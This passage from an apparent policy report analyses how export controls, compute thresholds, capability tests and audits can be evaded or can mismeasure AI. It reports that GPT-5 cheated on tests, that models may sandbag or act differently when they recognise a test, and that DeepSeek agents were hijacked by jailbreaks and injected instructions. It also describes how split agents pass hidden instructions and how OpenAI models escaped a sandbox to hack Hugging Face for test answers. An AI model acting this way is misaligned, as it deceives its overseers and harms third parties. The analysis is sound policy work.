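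In October 2023 BIS dropped the link condition. Data-centre chips now needed a licence if their TPP was at least 4,800, or if it was at least 1,600 and their performance density (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) was at least 5.92. BIS wanted to stop companies from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips", as quoted by Export Compliance Daily. CSET describes a lighter tier, with an expedited licence for sales to China, for data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 and a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Manufacturers couldn't evade the thresholds by mounting several weak chips on one circuit board, because the rule counted the whole board.

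Nvidia announced the H20 for China the next month. Its TPP was 2,368, just 32 below the lighter tier's threshold, and its density was about 2.9.

| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | Memory speed (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.0 | About 2,000 | Free until late 2023 |
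| H100 | 900 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 400 | 15,800 | 19 | 3,350 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Free until April 2025, then by licence |
| H200 | 900 | 15,800 | 19 | 4,800 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |

The A800 and H800 evaded the 2022 threshold, but the H20 was closer to compliance. It had about 85 percent less processing power than the H100, so a Chinese company would need nearly seven H20s to match the processing power of one H100. The 2023 rule therefore achieved much of what BIS wanted for training. But it did not limit memory speed, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. Fast memory helps most when a finished model is answering questions, which takes more computation as models reason for longer.

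Nvidia's first redesign cost it little, but the second was expensive because the company had to sell a much weaker chip, the H20, and risk BIS changing the rules again. When BIS told Nvidia in April 2025 that the H20 needed a licence, the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

### Licences for the H200

US policy then loosened. In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for the government receiving 15 percent of the proceeds. After a summit with Xi Jinping later that year, President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) estimates that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20. The H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which BIS had restricted in 2023.

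The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory speed below 6,500 GB/s. It seems to reflect some lessons from Nvidia's redesigns. It limits memory speed as well as processing performance, and it covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a manufacturer can't design a new one to fit. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.

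A licence still depends on officials' judgment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The government also imposed a 25 percent tariff on these chips, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* explains.

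Deliveries of H200s to China were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

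### The Entity List

Besides the chip thresholds, BIS runs the Entity List, which restricts sales to named targets, the best known of which is Huawei. Exporters need a licence to sell many kinds of American technology to a company on the list, including items that unlisted Chinese companies can buy without one.

The Entity List covers only the companies and subsidiaries it names. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, one of its phone businesses, to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, and reportedly transferred some of its research teams and advanced technology as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS never listed Honor, which resumed buying and licensing American technology. The sale was a legal and effective way to avoid the restrictions, but Huawei had to give up the business.

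Using an intermediary is less disruptive because the listed company keeps its business. Huawei had the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC make its Ascend AI chips by ordering through other chip designers, according to the same report. In September 2025, BIS listed several Chinese companies that it accused of supplying restricted equipment to SMIC, a listed chipmaker. American sellers have also broken the rules. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling its tools to a listed Chinese military university.

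BIS responded to the subsidiary problem with a rule extending the list's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule in November 2025, about six weeks after it took effect. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the suspension to the trade truce with China. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The rule would stop a listed company from buying through a wholly owned subsidiary, but not through one in which it holds 49 percent. It would not have covered Honor either, because Huawei had sold that company.

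Smuggling gets around both the thresholds and the list. In January 2026, American authorities were pursuing cases over $160 million of smuggled chips, according to *BIS H200 Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology vendor Introl. The case of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, may involve much larger sums. Some of those chips may have gone to China, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). That suspicion is unproven, and there is no reliable count of smuggled chips.

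The thresholds did more than the list to limit what Chinese AI companies could buy legally. Between late 2023 and 2025, a Chinese buyer couldn't get a chip as powerful as the H100 by changing its name or its owners. The list let BIS restrict a much wider range of goods for companies it distrusted, but officials had to keep adding names. They added 140 in December 2024 and another 65 in March and September 2025. Being listed was also less restrictive than it sounds, since BIS reportedly licensed more than $100 billion of exports to Huawei and SMIC between November 2020 and April 2021.

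### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company doesn't need to import chips if it can rent them over the internet. In 2023 BIS began requiring licences when companies headquartered in China bought controlled chips for their foreign subsidiaries. CSET pointed out at the time that they could still rent the same chips from foreign cloud providers. By November 2026 there was open concern in Washington that they were doing so in Southeast Asia, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026).

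BIS responded that month with a rule on data centres that serve customers headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre providing such customers with more than 12 million TPP in total. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers" that operate as a unit, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting one cluster between two buildings. The rule also requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, although American-owned buyers can qualify for an exemption.

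The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H200s. At the speed used earlier for the H100, that many chips would take about four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek's V3, and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. So the rule allows fairly serious work but not a frontier model. A Chinese company might rent just under the limit from several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train one large model across them.

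### Models under another company's name

An open-weight model is much easier to pass on than a chip, since a copy costs almost nothing. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and within two weeks Microsoft and Amazon were offering it on their cloud services. In February the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had fine-tuned to answer questions that Chinese censors suppress.

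All three companies identified DeepSeek by name, so neither step concealed its involvement. Rehosting doesn't defeat the purpose of a ban meant to keep data from DeepSeek, but it could defeat the purpose of a ban aimed at hidden flaws in the weights, which may remain after fine-tuning.

Customers can't always tell from a product's name which model it was built on. In March 2026 the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor confirmed the origin after a user noticed the name "kimi" in a technical identifier. It said about a quarter of the computation in the finished model came from the base and the rest from its own training. Cursor wasn't evading a listing, since it had permission to use Kimi and Moonshot wasn't subject to a ban like DeepSeek's. But an official checking product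 names against a list would have missed Kimi.

Composer 2 also shows that it can be hard to say whose model a derivative is. Cursor's additional training used about three times as much computation as the original model's training, far above the one-third threshold at which the EU treats a modified model as a new one with a new provider. A ban on AI "developed by" the original vendor might or might not cover Composer 2.

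Provenance tests, which look for signs that one model came from another, can settle some of these questions. They work best when the tester has both sets of weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so a close match across billions of numbers is strong evidence of copying. If a company keeps its weights private, testers have to look for peculiarities that the two models' answers share.

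In 2024 a team that included two Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The Chinese developers of MiniCPM recognised it as a copy of their own model. They had trained MiniCPM on unpublished scans to read ancient characters on bamboo strips, and Llama3-V could read the same characters and made the same mistakes. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V.

Other cases are less clear. In 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between certain statistics of the weights in Huawei's Pangu Pro and those in Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied basing its model on Qwen, and the dispute was never settled. Distillation can also mislead testers, since a student model imitates its teacher's outputs without containing its weights. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes called itself ChatGPT, which suggests it was trained on ChatGPT's text but not that it contained OpenAI's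 weights.

A government that cares about a model's origins would do better to make vendors declare the base model in their contracts, and to use provenance tests when it doubts a declaration. A false declaration would then break the contract, whereas Cursor's silence broke no government rule.

### Distillation and divided training

Distillation is the most obvious gap in compute thresholds. Harned describes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* how a company might use it in Europe. The company trains a teacher model above 10^25 FLOP but never offers it there. It then uses the teacher to train a smaller student below the threshold and sells only the student. Harned notes that the student can still count as having high-impact capabilities on other grounds, such as its benchmark results.

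California's definition, which New York now shares, counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This works well against a developer that trains in stages. It doesn't clearly cover distillation, because a student model that starts from fresh weights isn't a modified version of its teacher. New York legislators had included a clause in the RAISE Act covering distilled models if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computation, but they later removed it.

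| How the training is divided | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| One developer trains a model in several stages | Counts every stage | Counts every stage |
| A second company continues training the first company's model | Probably counts both companies' computation | Second company becomes a provider if it adds more than a third |
| A developer merges two separately trained models | Unclear | Counts both models' training |
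| A small model learns from a large one's outputs | Doesn't count the large model's training | Counts generating private outputs, but not the large model's training |

Suppose Larkspur trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and Brightwater continues the training with another 6 × 10^25. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, though neither company used 10^26 on its own. The California text seems to count the original training run no matter who did it, so Brightwater would be a frontier developer and the law would not cover Larkspur. A court could read it differently, because the text also refers to what "the developer" does.

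A distilled model loses some of its teacher's ability, and somebody still has to train the teacher. If Larkspur trains a teacher above 10^26 FLOP for its own use, it becomes a frontier developer in California even if it sells only the student, though it avoids the report due with each new frontier model. A company that distills somebody else's teacher escapes the rule completely, and far more cheaply. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the outputs would have cost about $480,000, compared with roughly $140 million for a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

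According to Anthropic, companies already distil competitors' models on a large scale. But they have good commercial reasons for this, and there is no documented case of a developer using distillation to stay below a legal threshold. The Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP aren't an example, because Anthropic attributes their low compute to efficient training.

Other gaps are also only predictions so far. Harned cites an experiment in which six open models working together beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on an instruction-following test, although each had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. It is unclear how a compute threshold would apply to such a group. A developer might also divide a training run among several cloud companies, but the law would still count the total, so this would help only a developer that intended to lie about that total. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance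 of AI Compute* that cloud companies' records cover only their own customers and that regulators rely on developers' own figures. President Biden's revoked order was easier to avoid in one respect, because its separate duty to report large computing clusters covered only those within a single data centre.

### Restructuring around a size trigger

A developer could try to stay below a revenue threshold by putting its laboratory in one company and its sales in another. California prevents the simplest version of this by counting affiliates' revenue. If Larkspur's laboratory earns $100 million and its sales subsidiary earns $600 million, California counts the combined $700 million against its $500 million threshold.

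To escape, Larkspur's owners would have to sell the laboratory to investors who really controlled it. The laboratory could then license its models to Larkspur for $400 million a year and remain in the lower tier. Companies sometimes sell a business to avoid restrictions, as Huawei did with Honor, but those restrictions threatened Honor's survival. Avoiding a safety framework and some quarterly summaries is hardly worth losing control of the laboratory that makes the company's main product. No developer is known to have restructured for this reason. Postponing sales until January would be simpler, but it would delay the upper tier by only a year and would probably cost more than compliance.

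Legislators can define affiliates by percentage of ownership or by control. A percentage is easier to check, but if the threshold is 50 percent, investors can stop at 49, much as chipmakers can design a chip to fall just below a chip threshold. The Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek sets the threshold at 20 percent, which leaves less room for this. A control test like California's is harder to evade, but regulators may need to see board agreements and contracts to apply it.

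### Capability tests and permissions

The lawful way to escape a capability trigger is to make the model worse at the dangerous task, as Moonshot did when it removed cyberattack material from Kimi's training data. The rule is meant to encourage this, but it makes the model less valuable to customers, who often want the same skill for legitimate work. Test results can also understate what a model can do.

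Affordance triggers are much easier to avoid, because an operator can divide permissions between agents. An email assistant that reads strangers' messages, sees private files and can reach the internet needs supervision under Meta's Rule of Two. Its operator could instead have one agent read the messages and pass summaries to a second agent that has the files and the connection. Neither agent appears to have all three properties, but an instruction hidden in a message could still reach the second agent through a summary.

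Meta's rule and Singapore's framework are voluntary, so operators have little reason to evade them on purpose. They could easily do so by accident, since companies often split large tasks among several small agents. A drafter could borrow BIS's approach to linked data centres and treat agents that pass information to one another as a single system. The second agent would then need a person's approval before it sent anything out.

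## What can be measured, by whom and when

A regulator can't catch a company that reports a false compute total or hides a model's origin unless someone can check these facts. Developers hold most of the facts that trigger AI rules, and some of those facts don't exist until long after the decisions that lawmakers want to influence.

| Trigger | Who holds the information | When it exists | Size of the error | Can an outsider check it? |
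|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named listing | Anyone can read the name, but only the host knows which weights are running | From release, or earlier for a vendor | Almost none for the name, but another model may be running behind it | The name, yes; the weights behind a service, rarely |
| Developer size | The company and its auditors | After the financial year ends | Small, once the rule settles what counts as revenue | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts |
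| Training compute | The developer and, in part, its cloud provider | As an estimate before training and a total afterwards | Small for the developer; a factor of 3 to 30 for outsiders | Partly, from records of chip use |
| Tested capability | Whoever runs the tests | Partly during training, mostly afterwards; it changes as users add tools | Large: one published range runs from 5 hours to 66 | Yes, with access to the model, but a failed test proves little |
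| Affordances | The operator | When the operator connects tools, and again at each change | None if the settings are right, but a connection left open by mistake defeats the rule | Only with access to the operator's systems |

### Which models exceed 10^26 FLOP

Developers can add up their own training compute fairly exactly, but outsiders have disagreed about whether any model has passed California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 16 October 2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above it, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. *What is California's AI safety law?*, which Brookings published after the governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, claimed that no current model met the threshold and placed it "several orders of magnitude" above current training runs.

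Brookings's claim that SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was orders of magnitude above the largest training runs was almost certainly wrong. If the gap were even two orders of magnitude, the largest runs would have used no more than 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI had identified over 30 models at 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Brookings also estimated that the law already covered five to eight companies. That is hard to reconcile with its claim about the threshold, because SB 53 covers only developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is defined as one above the threshold.

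On 30 November 2026, David Sacks gave a figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models. Four days later, Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26. Both can be right, since the largest models may come from other companies or be among the few Claude models that took 10^26 or more. Outsiders can't settle this from published figures, nearly all of which are developers' own reports or estimates.

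Epoch AI labels its estimates by confidence. It expects a "confident" estimate to be within a factor of about 3 of the true value nine times in ten, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 30. For a model that Epoch puts at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the "confident" range is about 7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, and the "speculative" range is about 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^27. Even the "confident" range includes values above and below California's threshold.

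An example shows where such a wide range comes from. Suppose an analyst learns from press reports that Larkspur trained a model on 50,000 H100 chips. Larkspur's engineers can read from their logs how long the run lasted and how fast the chips ran, but the analyst has to estimate both. The run may have lasted 50 days or 100, and each chip may have performed 3 × 10^14 useful operations a second or 4.5 × 10^14. The low figures give 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the high ones give 1.9 × 10^26, so the analyst can't tell whether SB 53 covers the model.

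A regulator with the power to see those logs would have little difficulty either. The disagreement is therefore a better argument for disclosure than against compute thresholds. SB 53 doesn't require developers to state training compute in their reports on frontier models, and a developer that believes its model is below the threshold doesn't have to file a report. The EU does require an estimate of training compute from developers that expect to cross its threshold.

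### Why a failed test proves little

A capability test gives a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a simulated network, it can break into that network. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. Good elicitation makes these other explanations less likely but can't rule them out, because a user may later find a method the testers didn't think of.

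Testers can also miss a capability by chance. A model that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts will fail all 20 of a tester's attempts about two times in three (0.98^20 = 0.67). A criminal gang that can make 200 attempts has a 98 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^200), assuming the attempts are independent and nobody stops the gang after the first few. Testers who see 20 failures in a row can be 95 percent confident only that the success rate is below about 14 percent.

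In June 2026, METR tried to find a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tried before, though it also misread some nuanced instructions. METR could not set an upper bound from these tasks and would have needed to build more hard ones. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

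METR usually reports a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the small number of very long tasks and to the best models having solved nearly all the others. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, officials could not have said confidently whether it covered Opus 4.6.

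Tests can overstate ability too. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may cheat. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes GPT-5 cheating many times. A simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one with staff watching it. A pass is strong evidence of a dangerous skill only if testers have checked how the model passed.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. A model that held back would score below its true ability, and one that behaved unusually well would look safer than it is. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often, and have stronger hidden abilities, than the company believes. For GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. METR also asked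 OpenAI a list of questions to check that the results weren't misleading. An outsider would struggle to do either check without the developer's help.

Measuring what a model would choose to do is even harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may simply have taught models to do well on the companies' benchmarks. A rule triggered by a model's tendency to undermine human control would rest on much weaker tests than one triggered by hacking skill.

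### Longer tasks and matters of judgment

METR updated its measurements in November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. At that rate, the time horizon of a developer's best model would more than triple between tests six months apart.

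The update's full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is the cost of paying skilled people to attempt each task, which testers need to do to learn how long it takes a human. If three people each attempted 60 tasks of 40 hours each, the work would take 7,200 hours and cost more than $1 million at $150 an hour. Less than four months later, testers would need tasks twice as long. They can save money by estimating the human times, as METR has done for many of its longest tasks, but this adds to the error.

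Some important abilities also can't be tested with answers that a computer can check. In one of METR's new tasks, models designed tests for AI systems, and METR's staff scored the designs and found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such poor results are easy to interpret, but once some of the designs are fairly good, the score will depend heavily on who marks them.

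Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends on similar judgments. METR, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at the company, according to Newsroom America. The threshold can apply once the pace doubles, but researchers from both organisations were very uncertain in that study about how to combine the evidence. A regulator would have had to decide despite the same uncertainty.

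### What companies show outside testers

METR had extensive access to non-public data for its study of research at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, and METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but the public can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

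METR had seen much less for an earlier review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (20 October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or alignment training.

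That reassurance will weaken as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. They also saw examples left out of the public version, which led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Outside testers often depend on the developer even when they can use the model themselves. To assess Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, but it ran only a few tests of its own. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could also edit the published summary before METR approved the final text.

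Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. They consider the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, the best of current practice. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company at the highest level, but nobody yet has the technology or organisation to do this. Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

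These limits apply to compute as well, since a company willing to mislead auditors about test results could also give them false training logs. But false logs would have to match the cloud provider's records and electricity bills, whereas a company could understate a capability by testing for it slightly less thoroughly.

### US government tests of DeepSeek

Outsiders can test a model much more freely when its developer publishes the weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published test results for several DeepSeek models, including an updated version of R1. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a way of wording requests to get around safeguards, the updated R1 complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Agents built on the updated R1 were also 12 times as likely, on average,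 as the American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

Singer and Phillips-Robins cite these tests as evidence that models below a compute threshold can still pose risks, since DeepSeek's latest models at the time were below California's threshold. The tests do support that point, but they measured how easily an attacker could misuse or hijack the models. A model can be easy to hijack and still be mediocre at hacking, and the same evaluation found that DeepSeek's best model lagged behind the American ones on cyber tasks. A capability trigger based on hacking skill might therefore miss DeepSeek's models too, so a drafter worried about hijacked agents should use a test of hijacking.

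The vendor's identity still mattered, because the Trump administration had told the center to evaluate Chinese models in particular. But officials measured DeepSeek with tests they could run on any model. The results are a better reason for the Pentagon to avoid DeepSeek's weights than suspicion alone.

### Names, weights and accounts

Checking a brand name takes a few seconds, but finding out which weights produced an answer is much harder. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users have no way to confirm that a response came from the model they asked for. A routing service, which passes customers' questions to different models, might secretly substitute a cheaper model. Good answers are weak evidence that the requested model was used, because a different model may give equally good ones.

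Anthropic's proposed remedy is a cryptographic proof. The provider commits to one set of weights, then attaches to each answer a proof that those weights produced it. Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026, but *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. An answer that normally costs a cent to produce would cost about 70 to 95 cents, which is far too much for everyday use.

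Spot checks would require less computation. If an inspector demanded proof of one answer in every thousand, chosen at random after the provider had replied, the extra computation would be about 7 to 10 percent. The inspector would soon catch a provider that often swapped models. But the proof would show only that the provider had used the weights it committed to, not who trained them, so a provider that had committed to a renamed DeepSeek model would pass every check. An inspector who suspected this would still need a provenance test.

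Revenue is easier to verify, because independent auditors already examine companies' accounts for investors and lenders. A developer that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts, as Anthropic now does after its recent stock market listing. A private developer may have audited accounts too, but a state would need the power to demand them.

Revenue figures arrive late, however. A developer can enter SB 53's upper tier on 1 January, but its auditors may not finish the previous year's accounts until March. Until then, a company that earned about $500 million may not know for certain which duties it has. The delay matters little for a leading laboratory with revenue in the billions.

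Accountants also have to decide which company counts as the seller. Suppose customers pay $600 million for Larkspur's models through a cloud company, which keeps 20 percent. If Larkspur is the seller, it has $600 million in revenue, which puts it in the upper tier. If the cloud company is the seller, Larkspur has $480 million, which puts it in the lower tier. Auditors have long-established rules for choosing between these treatments based on the contract.

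### Exact numbers and counting rules

A computer can count arithmetic operations, but no instrument can measure "severe harm", so people who favour compute thresholds have some grounds when they call compute objective and capability subjective, as they often do. However, the compute total depends on which operations the rule includes. Suppose Larkspur uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data. Its total is 7 × 10^25 FLOP if the rule counts only pre-training and 1.1 × 10^26 if it counts all three.

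| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, as Heim and Koessler prefer | 7 × 10^25 | No |
| Reinforcement learning as well, as in California | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Private synthetic data as well, as in the EU | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

All three totals are exact, and the model is the same in each row. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so Larkspur would probably be right to leave it out, but that choice doesn't change the model's ability to help an attacker.

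A capability test can give a regulator an exact number, such as how many of 20 simulated networks a model breaks into. Two honest testers will get the same count if they use the same tools, instructions and number of attempts. When testers disagree, it is usually over which tasks to include or what the score means for a real water company.

Measuring capability requires judgment more often than measuring compute does. Once officials have written the rules for counting compute, engineers can apply them to hundreds of models with few disputes, although the rules need revising when training methods change. Capability testers face new decisions for almost every model, because each model may need different tools or harder tasks. But their results are much more closely related to the danger that lawmakers care about.

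Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. A state could then start with compute, which it can administer now, and move to a capability test for a particular danger once testers can measure it reliably. Hacking is probably the best candidate, since a computer can check whether a model broke into a network. The regulator could publish testing rules, much as the European Commission publishes its counting rules, that fix the tools, the number of attempts and the spending on each attempt. Two laboratories would then get comparable scores, though a determined attacker with a larger budget might still get more out of the model.

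## What happened when the rules met real releases and incidents

AI rules have a short track record. Companies made the first hard decisions under their own frameworks in 2025, and California's SB 53 has been in force only since January 2026. In that time, some rules have failed because their trigger missed an important model, while others applied to the right company but required too little of it.

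### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one small trial of Claude Opus 4, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent. Anthropic could not tell from its tests whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so on 22 May 2025 it released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

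In effect, the safeguards applied because Anthropic couldn't rule the capability out. That is a sensible way to run a capability trigger, since a model that fails a test may still have the capability. If the rule had required proof of the capability, Anthropic could have released the model with ordinary safeguards.

Capability also looks like the right trigger here. Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day as Claude Opus 4 and kept it under the older, lighter safeguards. A rule based on model size, or one that named Anthropic, would have treated the two models alike.

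The duty is harder to judge. Anthropic added filters that block help with such weapons and more than 100 security controls to protect the weights. But it had loosened its security standard about a week earlier, and no law stopped it. Nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented an attack, because Anthropic never released Opus 4 without them for comparison.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

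By February 2026 California could fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. That month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman described as the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped safeguards its framework required at that level (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). These safeguards are meant to protect against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

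OpenAI replied that it needed them only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had given the narrower reading. Based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, OpenAI had found no long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

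The dispute is about whether two conditions are joined by "and":

| Reading of OpenAI's framework | Were the extra safeguards due? |
|---|---|
| High cyber capability is enough | Yes |
| High cyber capability and long-range autonomy are both necessary | Only if the model was autonomous enough |

OpenAI's reading has some logic, since a model that loses track of its task after a few minutes has less chance to sabotage anything. But OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Under Anthropic's precautionary approach to Opus 4, doubt about autonomy would have been a reason to add the safeguards.

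The critics have the stronger argument on timing, because a company that finds its own rule ambiguous should rewrite it before a release that depends on it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous. If the safety report changed the framework, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised version with reasons within 30 days, but it required nothing more if the report only explained what the framework had always meant.

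SB 53's trigger caused no trouble in this case. OpenAI said it had complied and did not dispute that the law covered it. The weakness was in what the law requires, because each developer writes the safety plan that the state then has to enforce. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, summarized the law's demands as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and then don't violate it or lie about it.

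The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. A private investigation would do little to clarify the framework's meaning for other developers, who need a published decision. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an independent report on carrying out SB 53, lists the level of detail in companies' frameworks among the choices that will shape the law for years.

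### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The attack took more than 17,000 automated actions over a few hours, and Hugging Face detected and stopped it without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible. It had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could hack, with the filters that normally block cyberattacks switched off. Although nobody had told them to attack another company, the models left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

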